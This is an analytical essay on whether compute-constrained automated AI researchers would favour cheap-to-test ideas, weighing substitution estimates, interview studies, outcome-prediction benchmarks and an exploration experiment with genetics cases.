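# Do AI researchers short of compute neglect ideas that are expensive to test?

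## The claim and what would make it true

Research in artificial intelligence (AI) has two main inputs, cognitive labour and compute. Cognitive labour is the thinking, coding and analysis done by people or AI systems. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train, run and test AI models. Companies divide their compute among several uses, such as training the next model and answering customers' requests, and the part they use for research tests is their experiment compute. Researchers need it because they can seldom tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works. They have to train one model with the method and another without it, and compare the two. Some ideas can be tested on a small model in an hour, but others show a benefit only at frontier scale, in experiments close in size to the largest current training runs.

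Until recently, people supplied nearly all the labour in AI research. AI companies now want to build automated researchers, which are AI systems that propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and read the results with little human help. A company that succeeded could copy its automated researchers like any other software, while more chips would still take time to make and install. The worry is that automated researchers would concentrate on ideas they can test quickly and with little compute, and that this would make progress faster at first but slower later.

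### The argument in steps

1. AI systems make cognitive labour plentiful.
2. Experiment compute does not grow nearly as fast.
3. Most ideas need a test, and every test uses some of the scarce compute.
4. Whoever allocates the compute therefore picks ideas with cheap tests, and ideas with expensive tests go untried.
5. Progress speeds up while good cheap ideas last, then falls below what a broader choice of ideas would have produced.

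AI labour could be plentiful because training an AI system takes far more compute than running one copy of it. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, estimates that the compute used to train a leading system could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. The useful workforce might be much smaller at first. If a system had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The copies also need chips, which cannot run experiments while they are running automated researchers.

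The premise that compute is scarce is less certain. Forethought held hardware constant to study what better software could do alone, but expected hardware to keep growing in practice. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a scenario in which AI systems fully improve themselves and only compute limits the pace, The Decoder reported. Compute can grow and still be scarce, to the extent that it grows more slowly than labour.

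In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) treats labour and compute as inputs that depend on each other. Researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas are good, and compute is useful only when researchers have tests worth running. Economists call such inputs complements, because a shortage of one limits what the other can add. Inputs that can replace each other are called substitutes, and it is disputed how far hard thinking can substitute for compute.

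The last step needs the most support, because picking the cheap test is often the right decision.

### Good sense and streetlight bias

People usually call this mistake the streetlight effect, after an old joke. An officer finds a drunk man searching for his wallet under a streetlight and asks whether he lost it there. The man says he more likely lost it across the street, but the light is better where he is.

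The man in the joke has no chance of finding the wallet where he is looking. Researchers are rarely in that position, since experiments that need little compute do turn up real improvements. Whether they are searching in the wrong place depends on numbers, as two invented ideas show. A laboratory can judge the worth of the first idea with little compute and a short wait, but needs a large or long experiment to judge the second.

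| | Cheap idea | Costly idea |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the test | 1 unit | 100 units |
| Chance of success | 2% | 10% |
| Improvement in software if it works | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected improvement | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Yield per unit of compute | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Yield per unit of compute is an idea's chance of success times its gain, divided by the compute needed to test it. The 100-unit idea has a higher chance of success and a larger gain than a one-unit idea, but half the yield. A laboratory with 100 units could test a hundred different one-unit ideas, expect two to work, and gain about 1%. If it used all its compute on the 100-unit idea, it would have a 10% chance of gaining 5%, which is worth 0.5% on average. Testing the one-unit ideas first is therefore right for immediate yield. The order would reverse if the 100-unit idea's chance of success were above 20%, or if the one-unit ideas'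 chance were below 1%.

The answer also depends on labour. Suppose every idea takes a researcher one month to work out and code, however much compute its test needs. A month on the compute-heavy idea then brings an expected gain of 0.5%, and a month on a compute-light one brings 0.01%. So a laboratory with few researchers and idle chips should take the compute-heavy idea, while one with countless automated researchers and busy chips should take the compute-light ones. Well-run and badly run laboratories alike would drift towards compute-light tests as AI labour grows, so the drift alone is not evidence of a mistake.

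Streetlight bias here means working on ideas that take little compute to test more than is best for long-run progress. Immediate yield can be a misleading guide to this bias for three reasons. An idea that takes a lot of compute to test may, if it works, open up a whole line of further ideas, whose value the table leaves out. The best compute-light ideas get used up, so over many periods the hundredth test may be worth much less than the first. And a gain found in a small experiment may not transfer, meaning that it may not appear in a larger one. If only half of the compute-light ideas' gains transferred, their true yield would be 0.005%, the same as the compute-heavy idea's, and a laboratory that looked only at its small experiments would not notice.

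### Cheap, quick, easy to code, easy to score

People who discuss this question often treat four properties of a test as one: it uses little compute, it finishes quickly, its code is easy to write, and it produces a clear numerical score. These properties often occur together, but a test can have any one of them without the others.

An experiment can use a lot of compute without taking long. Ten thousand chips running for an hour use as much compute as one chip running for ten thousand hours, or nearly fourteen months. Forethought counts compute and waiting time as separate obstacles to very fast progress. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI systems could take months. Extra chips shorten the wait only where researchers can split the work among them.

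Ease of coding is another separate factor. Doubling the size of a model may take one changed line of code but require a very expensive training run. A new low-level routine for the chips might take an engineer weeks to write and only a few minutes to check. Plentiful AI labour makes coding much easier but doesn't directly lower the price of the training run. It could therefore free researchers to try ideas they had avoided as too laborious, including some that need a lot of compute.

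A clear score can mislead even where compute plays no part. The magazine Discover uses the streetlight joke to explain an error in cardiology. In the early 1980s doctors began giving heart-attack patients drugs to steady the heartbeat, because patients with steady heartbeats survived more often. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but by the early 1990s cardiologists had realised that they were also killing about 56,000 patients a year. Doctors had judged the treatment by the heartbeat, which they could check at once, and had overlooked deaths, which took longer to count. An automated researcher that improves a model's score on a standard test could make the same mistake even with unlimited chips.

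Scarce experiment compute leads directly to only one of these preferences, the one for ideas that take little compute to test. A scientist who avoids a ten-year study because her grant lasts three years is responding to the study's length. Her case is relevant to the claim about AI by analogy, so it is weaker evidence than a case in which compute was the constraint.

### Why the research feedback parameter matters

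The harm streetlight bias could do depends partly on how much AI research speeds up further AI research. Forethought measures this with the research feedback parameter, r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work, including research.

Forethought illustrates the idea with a simple model. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, then four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2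 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and progress speeds up on the same chips. The pace stays constant when each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, which is r = 1.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, which is about 35% longer at r = 0.7 and about 37% shorter at r = 3. If r were above 1, progress could keep accelerating with hardware fixed, at least until it neared some physical limit or r fell.

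The estimates of r are close to 1, the threshold between research speeding up and slowing down. Forethought relies on work by the research institute Epoch AI, whose central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation. If r were 1.4 and a poor choice of ideas cut it by 30%, it would fall just below 1, and research would slow down instead of speeding up. Epoch AI also measured research effort by the number of researchers, over years in which those researchers gained a great deal of compute, so some of the apparent return to labour may be a return to compute.

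Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the shortage of compute by reducing how much each experiment needs. This lets a laboratory test more ideas, both those that need little compute and those that need a lot, but it doesn't change the order in which the laboratory should test them. If efficiency doubles and every test needs half as much compute, the idea in the table that needs less compute still has twice the yield of the other.

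### How far AI research is automated

AI companies report that they have automated a good deal of their research labour but very little of the choice of what to research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. People had still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and they still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Later that month, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads"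 means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Both companies' figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's also depend on its own product. Claude models studied how staff carried out about 15,000 sampled tasks and then rated the degree of automation, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote more cautiously that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

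If people still decide which experiments to run, any streetlight bias at these companies today is mostly theirs. The claim is about what happens once automated researchers make that decision.

The evidence is mixed on whether compute is the main constraint on AI research. OpenAI called it "another gating factor" that may grow in importance as other bottlenecks shrink, and one episode suggests that its researchers had experiments waiting for compute. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to such models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but its compute had grown as well, and the count does not separate large experiments from small ones. The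 Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described human review of Claude's code as the new bottleneck at Anthropic in June.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next twelve months, but had no confidence in this conclusion. The conclusion counts somewhat against the premise that compute is scarce, though only for one company and one year. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

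Tadepalli suggests that the shortage might not have shown because a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's speed-up, whereas METR estimates about 80%. If he is right, Anthropic's compute grew along with its labour, so its record is a poor guide to a company that cannot buy more chips.

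No company has yet had automated researchers choose among ideas while experiment compute stays fixed, which is the situation the claim describes. The evidence therefore has to come from a thought experiment and from similar cases, such as scientists outside AI, machine-learning researchers with small budgets, and early AI agents. Three questions apply to each. Did the researchers favour ideas that took few resources to test? Did that lower long-run results, compared with what the same resources could have achieved on other ideas? What, if anything, changed their behaviour?

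## Nine hundred times the research labour without extra compute

No real company matches the one in the claim, so the first case is imaginary. In March 2024, interviewers described it to five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports their answers. In the imaginary company, 30 digital copies have replaced each employee. Each copy has the skills of the person it replaced but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much cognitive labour as before. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the rate of recent years. The copies run on additional chips that the company gets for free, so they don't compete with experiments for hardware.

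Most of the researchers thought the company's main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said AI research had already reached that point, because experiments were queuing for compute. Forethought summarised the researchers' guesses as progress 2 to 20 times faster than normal.

| Researcher | Normal progress, and the time it would take | Speed-up | Gain from running experiments at smaller scales |
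|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2–2.5; 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 10 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10; 2.5–3.3 | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3; 5–10 | 15–20% |

The figure of 20 comes from one researcher, and the other four put the speed-up between 1.5 and 10. Even a 20-fold speed-up is small compared with a 900-fold increase in labour. The researchers disagreed widely about how much smaller experiments would help. One expected them to speed up experimental work by 5%, and another by a factor of ten. They disagreed even more about setting better priorities for people and chips, with estimates ranging from 5% to somewhere between 10 and 100 times.

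If automated researchers neglected ideas that take a lot of compute to test, progress should be fast at first and slower later. Of the three researchers who gave answers for more than one period, only Researcher 4 described anything like this. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months and the next seven years' worth to take roughly three years, so the speed-up would fall from 10 times to between 2 and 3 times. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow with time. A slowdown could also happen without neglect. One interviewee thought that returns would diminish once the company had used up the readily available advances, unless compute grew too, and this could happen even if the company chose its experiments perfectly. Another interviewee expected a discovery as important as the transformer (the design behind current language models) within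 3 to 10 years, and thought that plentiful labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work that followed.

### Where the labour would go

In several answers, interviewees suggested research that needs little compute. Small experiments are usually limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, so a company with abundant coding labour could run many more. Large experiments would benefit less, because researchers already fix most bugs at a small scale before starting a large run. One interviewee recommended work on scaffolding, the prompts and supporting software that help a finished model work through a task, and on fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further for a particular use. Fine-tuning takes little compute, and this researcher thought it was short of talent more than of chips.

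One researcher also warned that many small experiments would have limited value if their results did not hold at larger scales, because some methods, perhaps including training on human feedback, work only in large models. Choosing the smallest scale that still gave useful information would partly solve this problem.

These answers are weaker evidence of a drift towards ideas that take little compute to test than they seem, because the interviewers raised much of the subject themselves. Their script included a question about running experiments "at smaller scales wherever possible", to be asked if the researcher had not mentioned it. They then asked for tasks that could bring massive gains without hitting a bottleneck, and suggested fine-tuning and similar methods to anyone who had not thought of them. The script had no question about whether ideas that need large experiments would be neglected,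 or what harm that would do in the long run.

The sample was also small and one-sided. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario also has gaps. A company with so much labour would probably use some of it to get more chips, by designing them or earning the money to buy them, and real AI systems would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Nobody has experience of such a ratio of labour to compute. This August, OpenAI's staff had 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for each human workday, far short of 900.

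### A formula for labour and compute

Whether 900 times the labour brings twice the progress or twenty times depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's earlier report on automated AI research, examined this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is the scenario in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. Davidson used a standard formula from economics:

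Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of AI software progress, K is research compute and L is cognitive labour. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when ρ is above zero and complements when it is below.

If K and L both equal 1 today, then Y equals 1. Suppose labour then grows without limit while compute stays at 1. For negative ρ, L^ρ is 1 divided by a growing number, so the labour term shrinks towards zero and Y approaches [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K. Since K = 1, the pace of progress can never rise above α^(1/ρ), however many researchers the company adds. The table uses Davidson's value of 0.5 for α.

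| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | none |

The interviewees' range of 2 to 20 corresponds to values of ρ from about −1 to about −0.07. That covers nearly everything from a severe bottleneck to almost none, so the interviews do little to narrow down ρ. The conversion is also approximate, because the interviewees were averaging over years in which compute would grow and good ideas would become harder to find, while the formula describes a single moment.

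The formula shows why a company with plentiful labour would avoid compute-heavy ideas. One more unit of compute is worth α/(1−α) × (L/K)^(1−ρ) times as much as one more unit of labour. With α = 0.5, this ratio starts at 1. With 900 times the labour and ρ = −0.2, it rises to about 3,500. A well-run company would then use much more labour to save a little compute. But K measures only total compute, so a thousand small experiments are the same in the formula as one large experiment that uses as much compute in total. The formula therefore can't show whether the company has stopped testing the ideas that matter most.

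### The case for a bottleneck and the replies

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that compute and labour may well be complements, in which case software progress would accelerate only until compute ran short. Davidson quotes them as saying that they knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they used one for American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who had found complements, with ρ at about −0.4. Davidson takes this value to imply that AI progress would be capped at about six times today's pace.

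Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives two further reasons for doubt. Experiments probably play a big part in progress, and better software elsewhere may not much reduce the compute they need. Hardware and software have also improved at similar rates in the past, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms.

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Studies of substitution often cover about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The studies also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Studies over longer periods find values of ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new balance of inputs, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks.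 Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He based this ceiling on thinking through, and discussing with AI researchers, what a company could do with unlimited labour, rather than on measurement.

Some of the methods he has in mind would reduce the compute a given experiment needs. Better design could get more information out of each run, and constant monitoring would let the company stop a failing run early. These savings could help ideas that take a lot of compute to test. In the earlier example, the larger test needs 100 units of compute and has a 10% chance of success. If researchers could recognise every failure after 20 units, the test would use 28 units on average and its yield would rise from 0.005% to about 0.018% per unit, above the 0.01% for the idea with the smaller test. However, if researchers could also stop failing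 small tests a fifth of the way through, that idea's yield would rise to about 0.046%, putting it ahead again. The small tests in this example fail more often, so they gain more from early stopping. Early stopping could also hurt ideas whose benefits appear only late in training, since an impatient researcher would stop those runs too.

Davidson's stronger reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Software progress therefore increases both labour and experiments, whereas the original argument assumed that one of them stayed fixed. In the formula, efficiency acts like additional K, and the ceiling rises in proportion. A tenfold gain would lift the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from about 6 to about 57 times today's pace. It would also bring some untestable ideas within reach, because a test that had needed twice the laboratory's total compute would now fit within it.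 All this depends on experiments getting cheaper as fast as AI labour does, which Epoch AI doubted.

Davidson also argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that avoids compute-heavy experiments. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, rely on scaffolding, or have AI systems generate data to train their successors. The company would focus on whichever route made the best use of plentiful labour.

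This reply assumes the shift to low-compute research that worries supporters of the streetlight argument. Davidson and those supporters can agree that a company full of automated researchers would make this shift, and disagree about how much it would find. If small experiments and scaffolding hold enough good ideas for many years of progress, the shift does little harm. If those ideas run out, compute again limits the company's pace, and it has few results from large experiments to build on. Davidson himself considers a bottleneck quite possible. In what he calls a rough research note, he gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) by at least 100,000 in under a year.

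### Experiments near the frontier

A sceptic could accept that experiments come to need less compute but object that the useful ones do not. Suppose only near-frontier experiments are useful, such as those that each use 1% of a laboratory's compute. The laboratory can run a hundred of these at once, and better algorithms don't change that number.

Davidson raises this objection and answers it in two ways. First, researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they may be able to extrapolate from ones that use a smaller and smaller share of the compute. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. If these experiments had been the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and Davidson says it did not.

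The historical point is good evidence that the pace of progress doesn't depend only on the number of near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence that a company could safely neglect them. Companies kept training larger models throughout those ten years, and every large run gave them some information about which methods worked at the new size. That information covered only the methods they had included, most of which had presumably looked promising in smaller tests. There is no historical example of a field that stopped enlarging its biggest experiments and kept up its rate of discovery.

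A University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran some small tests of its own. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the team reports that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If that continues to hold, a company could keep finding improvements with small experiments and still miss the biggest ones.

### Two opposite estimates from the same data

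Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI companies. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. The idea is to see how companies respond when prices change. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs down will increase its compute per worker by some percentage, σ:

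ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

This σ is the elasticity of substitution, and it equals 1/(1−ρ). Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements.

With research compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily and there is no ceiling. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, and estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without more frontier experiments.

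The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If we count what they bought as raw compute, they shifted spending towards the input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if compute and labour are substitutes. If we count it as frontier experiments, they shifted spending towards an input that was getting more expensive relative to wages, which suggests that labour could not replace it.

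The frontier estimate deserves less weight than its precision suggests. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also means that, once their calculation adjusts for training compute, the ratio of research compute to staff varies only with the number of staff. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research compute to training compute changed much.

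The estimate based on raw compute has problems too. It stayed above 1 in tests that used only DeepMind's data, left out 2024 or started in 2020, but it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when the price of compute was calculated differently. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, within Davidson's preferred range.

The disagreement is about how well gains transfer from small experiments to large ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is a reliable guide, a laboratory can run a thousand of them for the compute of one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu include a multiplier for this and treat it as fixed, but automated researchers might raise it by becoming better at extrapolation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still found almost no evidence on how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, because studies of AI's help to researchers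 do not report capability in a form that fits the calculation.

### Predicting results before running the experiment

Thinking would replace compute most directly if an AI system could predict how an experiment would turn out. In principle it always could, as in the extreme case Davidson mentions, where unlimited AI workers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. In practice, a prediction helps only if it takes much less compute than the experiment and is accurate enough to act on.

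*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether a system could predict which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The system chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs, where guessing at random would give 50%. Such predictions help a laboratory rank its ideas, but to choose between a test that needs little compute and one that needs a lot, the laboratory also has to estimate how much each idea would improve results.

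For *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight machine-learning competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it in a plausible way. They then gave five current models each program, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269 changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Always guessing that the score would get worse would have been right a little over half the time. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results, with large differences between tasks. The researchers calculated that if it chose one idea from a large number, that idea would achieve on average about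 70% of the best idea's gain.

All five models predicted smaller changes than actually occurred. For an actual change of two units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. A sensible forecaster with incomplete information will also miss the extremes, so this gap does not on its own show a bias against ideas with large effects. The published figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8. Its forecasts were therefore not too low for the information it had, but it could not predict which ideas would have the large effects.

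*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave the models more information, including the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores. It compared the models' predictions of scores for 1,173 experiments, drawn from four research tasks, with two simple rules. Guessing that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.608, and guessing the best score so far gave 0.561. Repeated runs of the same experiments differed enough that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half the gap between the last-score rule and that limit. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continued, they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

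Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how much compute good judgement saves. In their main test, an AI model or a human expert chose the experiments, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best human attempt needed about 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the uncertainty runs from 1.15 to 4.37. To see whether more thinking would save more compute, they made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, at 53% greater total cost, but the uncertainty range includes no gain. With the extra thinking, it often wrote down its predictions and its reasons for stopping a run early. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely abandoned an idea partway through, so models do not yet reliably do the early stopping that Davidson counts on.

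Training a model specially for prediction can help a lot. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict what machine-learning programs would print when run. It was right for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, against 41.1% for the best general-purpose model in the comparison. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, which would be a problem if such a system were used to help choose between quick and slow experiments.

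Predictions are much less accurate in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), leading models predicted 14–26% of experimental outcomes correctly, and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They were right 80% of the time on questions they considered predictable and 5% of the time on the rest. The models had no comparable ability, which a laboratory needs to decide which experiments it can safely skip.

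Better prediction could reduce streetlight bias or make it worse. A system that made small tests unnecessary would free compute for large ones, but one that worked only for small tests would make ideas that take little compute to test more attractive. If it doubled the success rate of those ideas in the earlier example from 2% to 4%, their yield would be four times that of the compute-heavy idea instead of twice. So far, the evidence on machine learning comes mostly from small tests. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, and Jaffe and Sherburn gave each project a single chip and chose tasks whose results were quick to check.

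## A gem-hunting experiment and the search for disease genes

Researchers also learn which ideas are promising from experiments that other people have already run. This usually helps them, but *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) argues that it can leave everyone worse off. The working paper, revised in June 2025 and not peer-reviewed, combines a mathematical model, a laboratory game and a study of forty years of genetics. All three are about the choice between exploration (trying options of unknown value) and exploitation (using options already known to be good).

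They use "streetlight effect" to mean being drawn towards a known result, whereas streetlight bias means being drawn towards cheap tests. The two can occur together, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### How a fairly good result can stop a search

In the model, several researchers choose among projects over two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high payoff. The researchers know how common each kind is, but not which project is which. In each period they choose in turn and can see what the others have picked. At the end of each period, everyone learns the payoff of every chosen project. If two researchers choose the same project, both get its full payoff. Each researcher cares only about her own total payoff.

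The paper's example has five researchers and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an unknown project is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 on average.

With no information, all the projects look equally good. The researchers can therefore try one each without lowering their expected payoff, and they see every project's payoff before the second period. There is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one project yields 15. The best of the five yields about 11 on average, and everyone can choose it in the second period. The group's expected total over both periods is 5 × (3.6 + 11.0), or about 73.

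Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6. A researcher who chooses it twice gets 12. If she tries an unknown project first, she gives up 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 on average in the first period. In return, she has a 20% chance of getting 15 instead of 6 in the second, which is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Exploring would leave her 0.6 worse off on average, so she takes the known project both times, and so does everyone else. The group gets 60 and never finds a project worth 15.

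Each researcher has judged her own interests correctly. But her discovery would also have been worth 1.8 to each of the other four, so one exploration would have cost 2.4 and brought the group 9. Hoelzemann and colleagues describe the result as free-riding, in which people rely on others' exploration and explore too little themselves. In this example, though, nobody is waiting for someone else to explore. A researcher working alone would make the same choice, and she would be right to, because nobody else would miss out.

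Comparing 73 with 60 slightly understates the loss, because the 73 is an average over every possible set of projects, while the 60 applies only when one of them is medium. If one project is medium but nobody knows it, the researchers try all five and expect about 77, with a 59% chance of finding a 15.

With the other numbers unchanged, the effect occurs only if the medium project is worth between about 5.5 and 7.5. Below that range, researchers explore for their own benefit. Above that range, the group gets more from the known project than it could expect with no information.

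A longer game would reduce the problem but not remove it. Hoelzemann and colleagues leave longer games to future work, but the example is easy to extend. With a third period, a researcher could use a discovery twice, so exploring would gain her 3.6 and lose her 2.4. Two of the five researchers would then explore. The other three would free-ride in the ordinary sense, leaving the exploring to those two, because a third attempt would be worth only 2.3 to the person making it. The group would have a 36% chance of finding a 15 in the first period, compared with 59% if its members tried all four unknown projects.

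### Topazes, rubies and diamonds

To see whether people behave this way, the economists ran an online game in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students in Vienna. They each played 20 rounds in groups of five. Every round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. Some groups began with all the mountains hidden, while others saw what was behind one of them. Each participant was paid for one randomly chosen round, which gave them a reason to play every round well.

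The experiment had 720 rounds in total. The main results come from 480 of them, played by 120 people, in which everyone who chose a mountain got the full value of its gem. The other 240 rounds tested competition. The averages for the 480 rounds were:

| Gem shown at the start | Group earnings, as a share of the maximum | Hidden mountains explored | Diamond found, where there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
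| None | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Topaz | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Ruby | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Diamond | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that showing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5%. It also lowered exploration by 38.6 percentage points and the chance of finding a diamond by 56 points. Showing a topaz had no clear effect, so the harm did not come from information as such.

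Groups that saw a ruby earned 4.8 more than uninformed groups in the first period but 8.0 less in the second. This early gain followed by a loss matches the pattern feared for automated researchers, although the second period here was only one more choice.

Earnings fell much less than discoveries because a diamond was worth less than twice as much as a ruby. If a diamond had been worth a hundred rubies, missing one would have reduced earnings far more, but players would also have had much more reason to look for it.

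The participants explored more than the model predicted. Under every set of payoffs, a player who cared only about her own average earnings should have taken the ruby, yet groups that saw one still explored nearly half the hidden mountains. Attitudes to risk explain some of the variation. The most cautious quarter of players were 13 percentage points less likely than others to pass up the ruby in the first period, and the least cautious quarter were 17 points more likely. Nobody played alone, so the experiment can't show whether players who took the ruby disregarded the other players or just preferred a sure thing.

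Earlier versions of the work also found a large fall in discoveries. In a draft of *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2022) reported experiments run from Toronto in which individual payoffs fell by 12% and the group's chance of finding the best option fell by 48 percentage points. The abstract of the paper as first issued in 2024 gave falls of 17% and 54%. The effect on earnings is less settled than the effect on discovery.

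### Early leads in genetics

Tangier disease is a rare condition in which people have extremely low levels of HDL, or "good" cholesterol. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. They did not find the real cause, mutations in a gene called ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and identified the responsible gene, APC, in 1991. They had published a similar number of papers on each disease.

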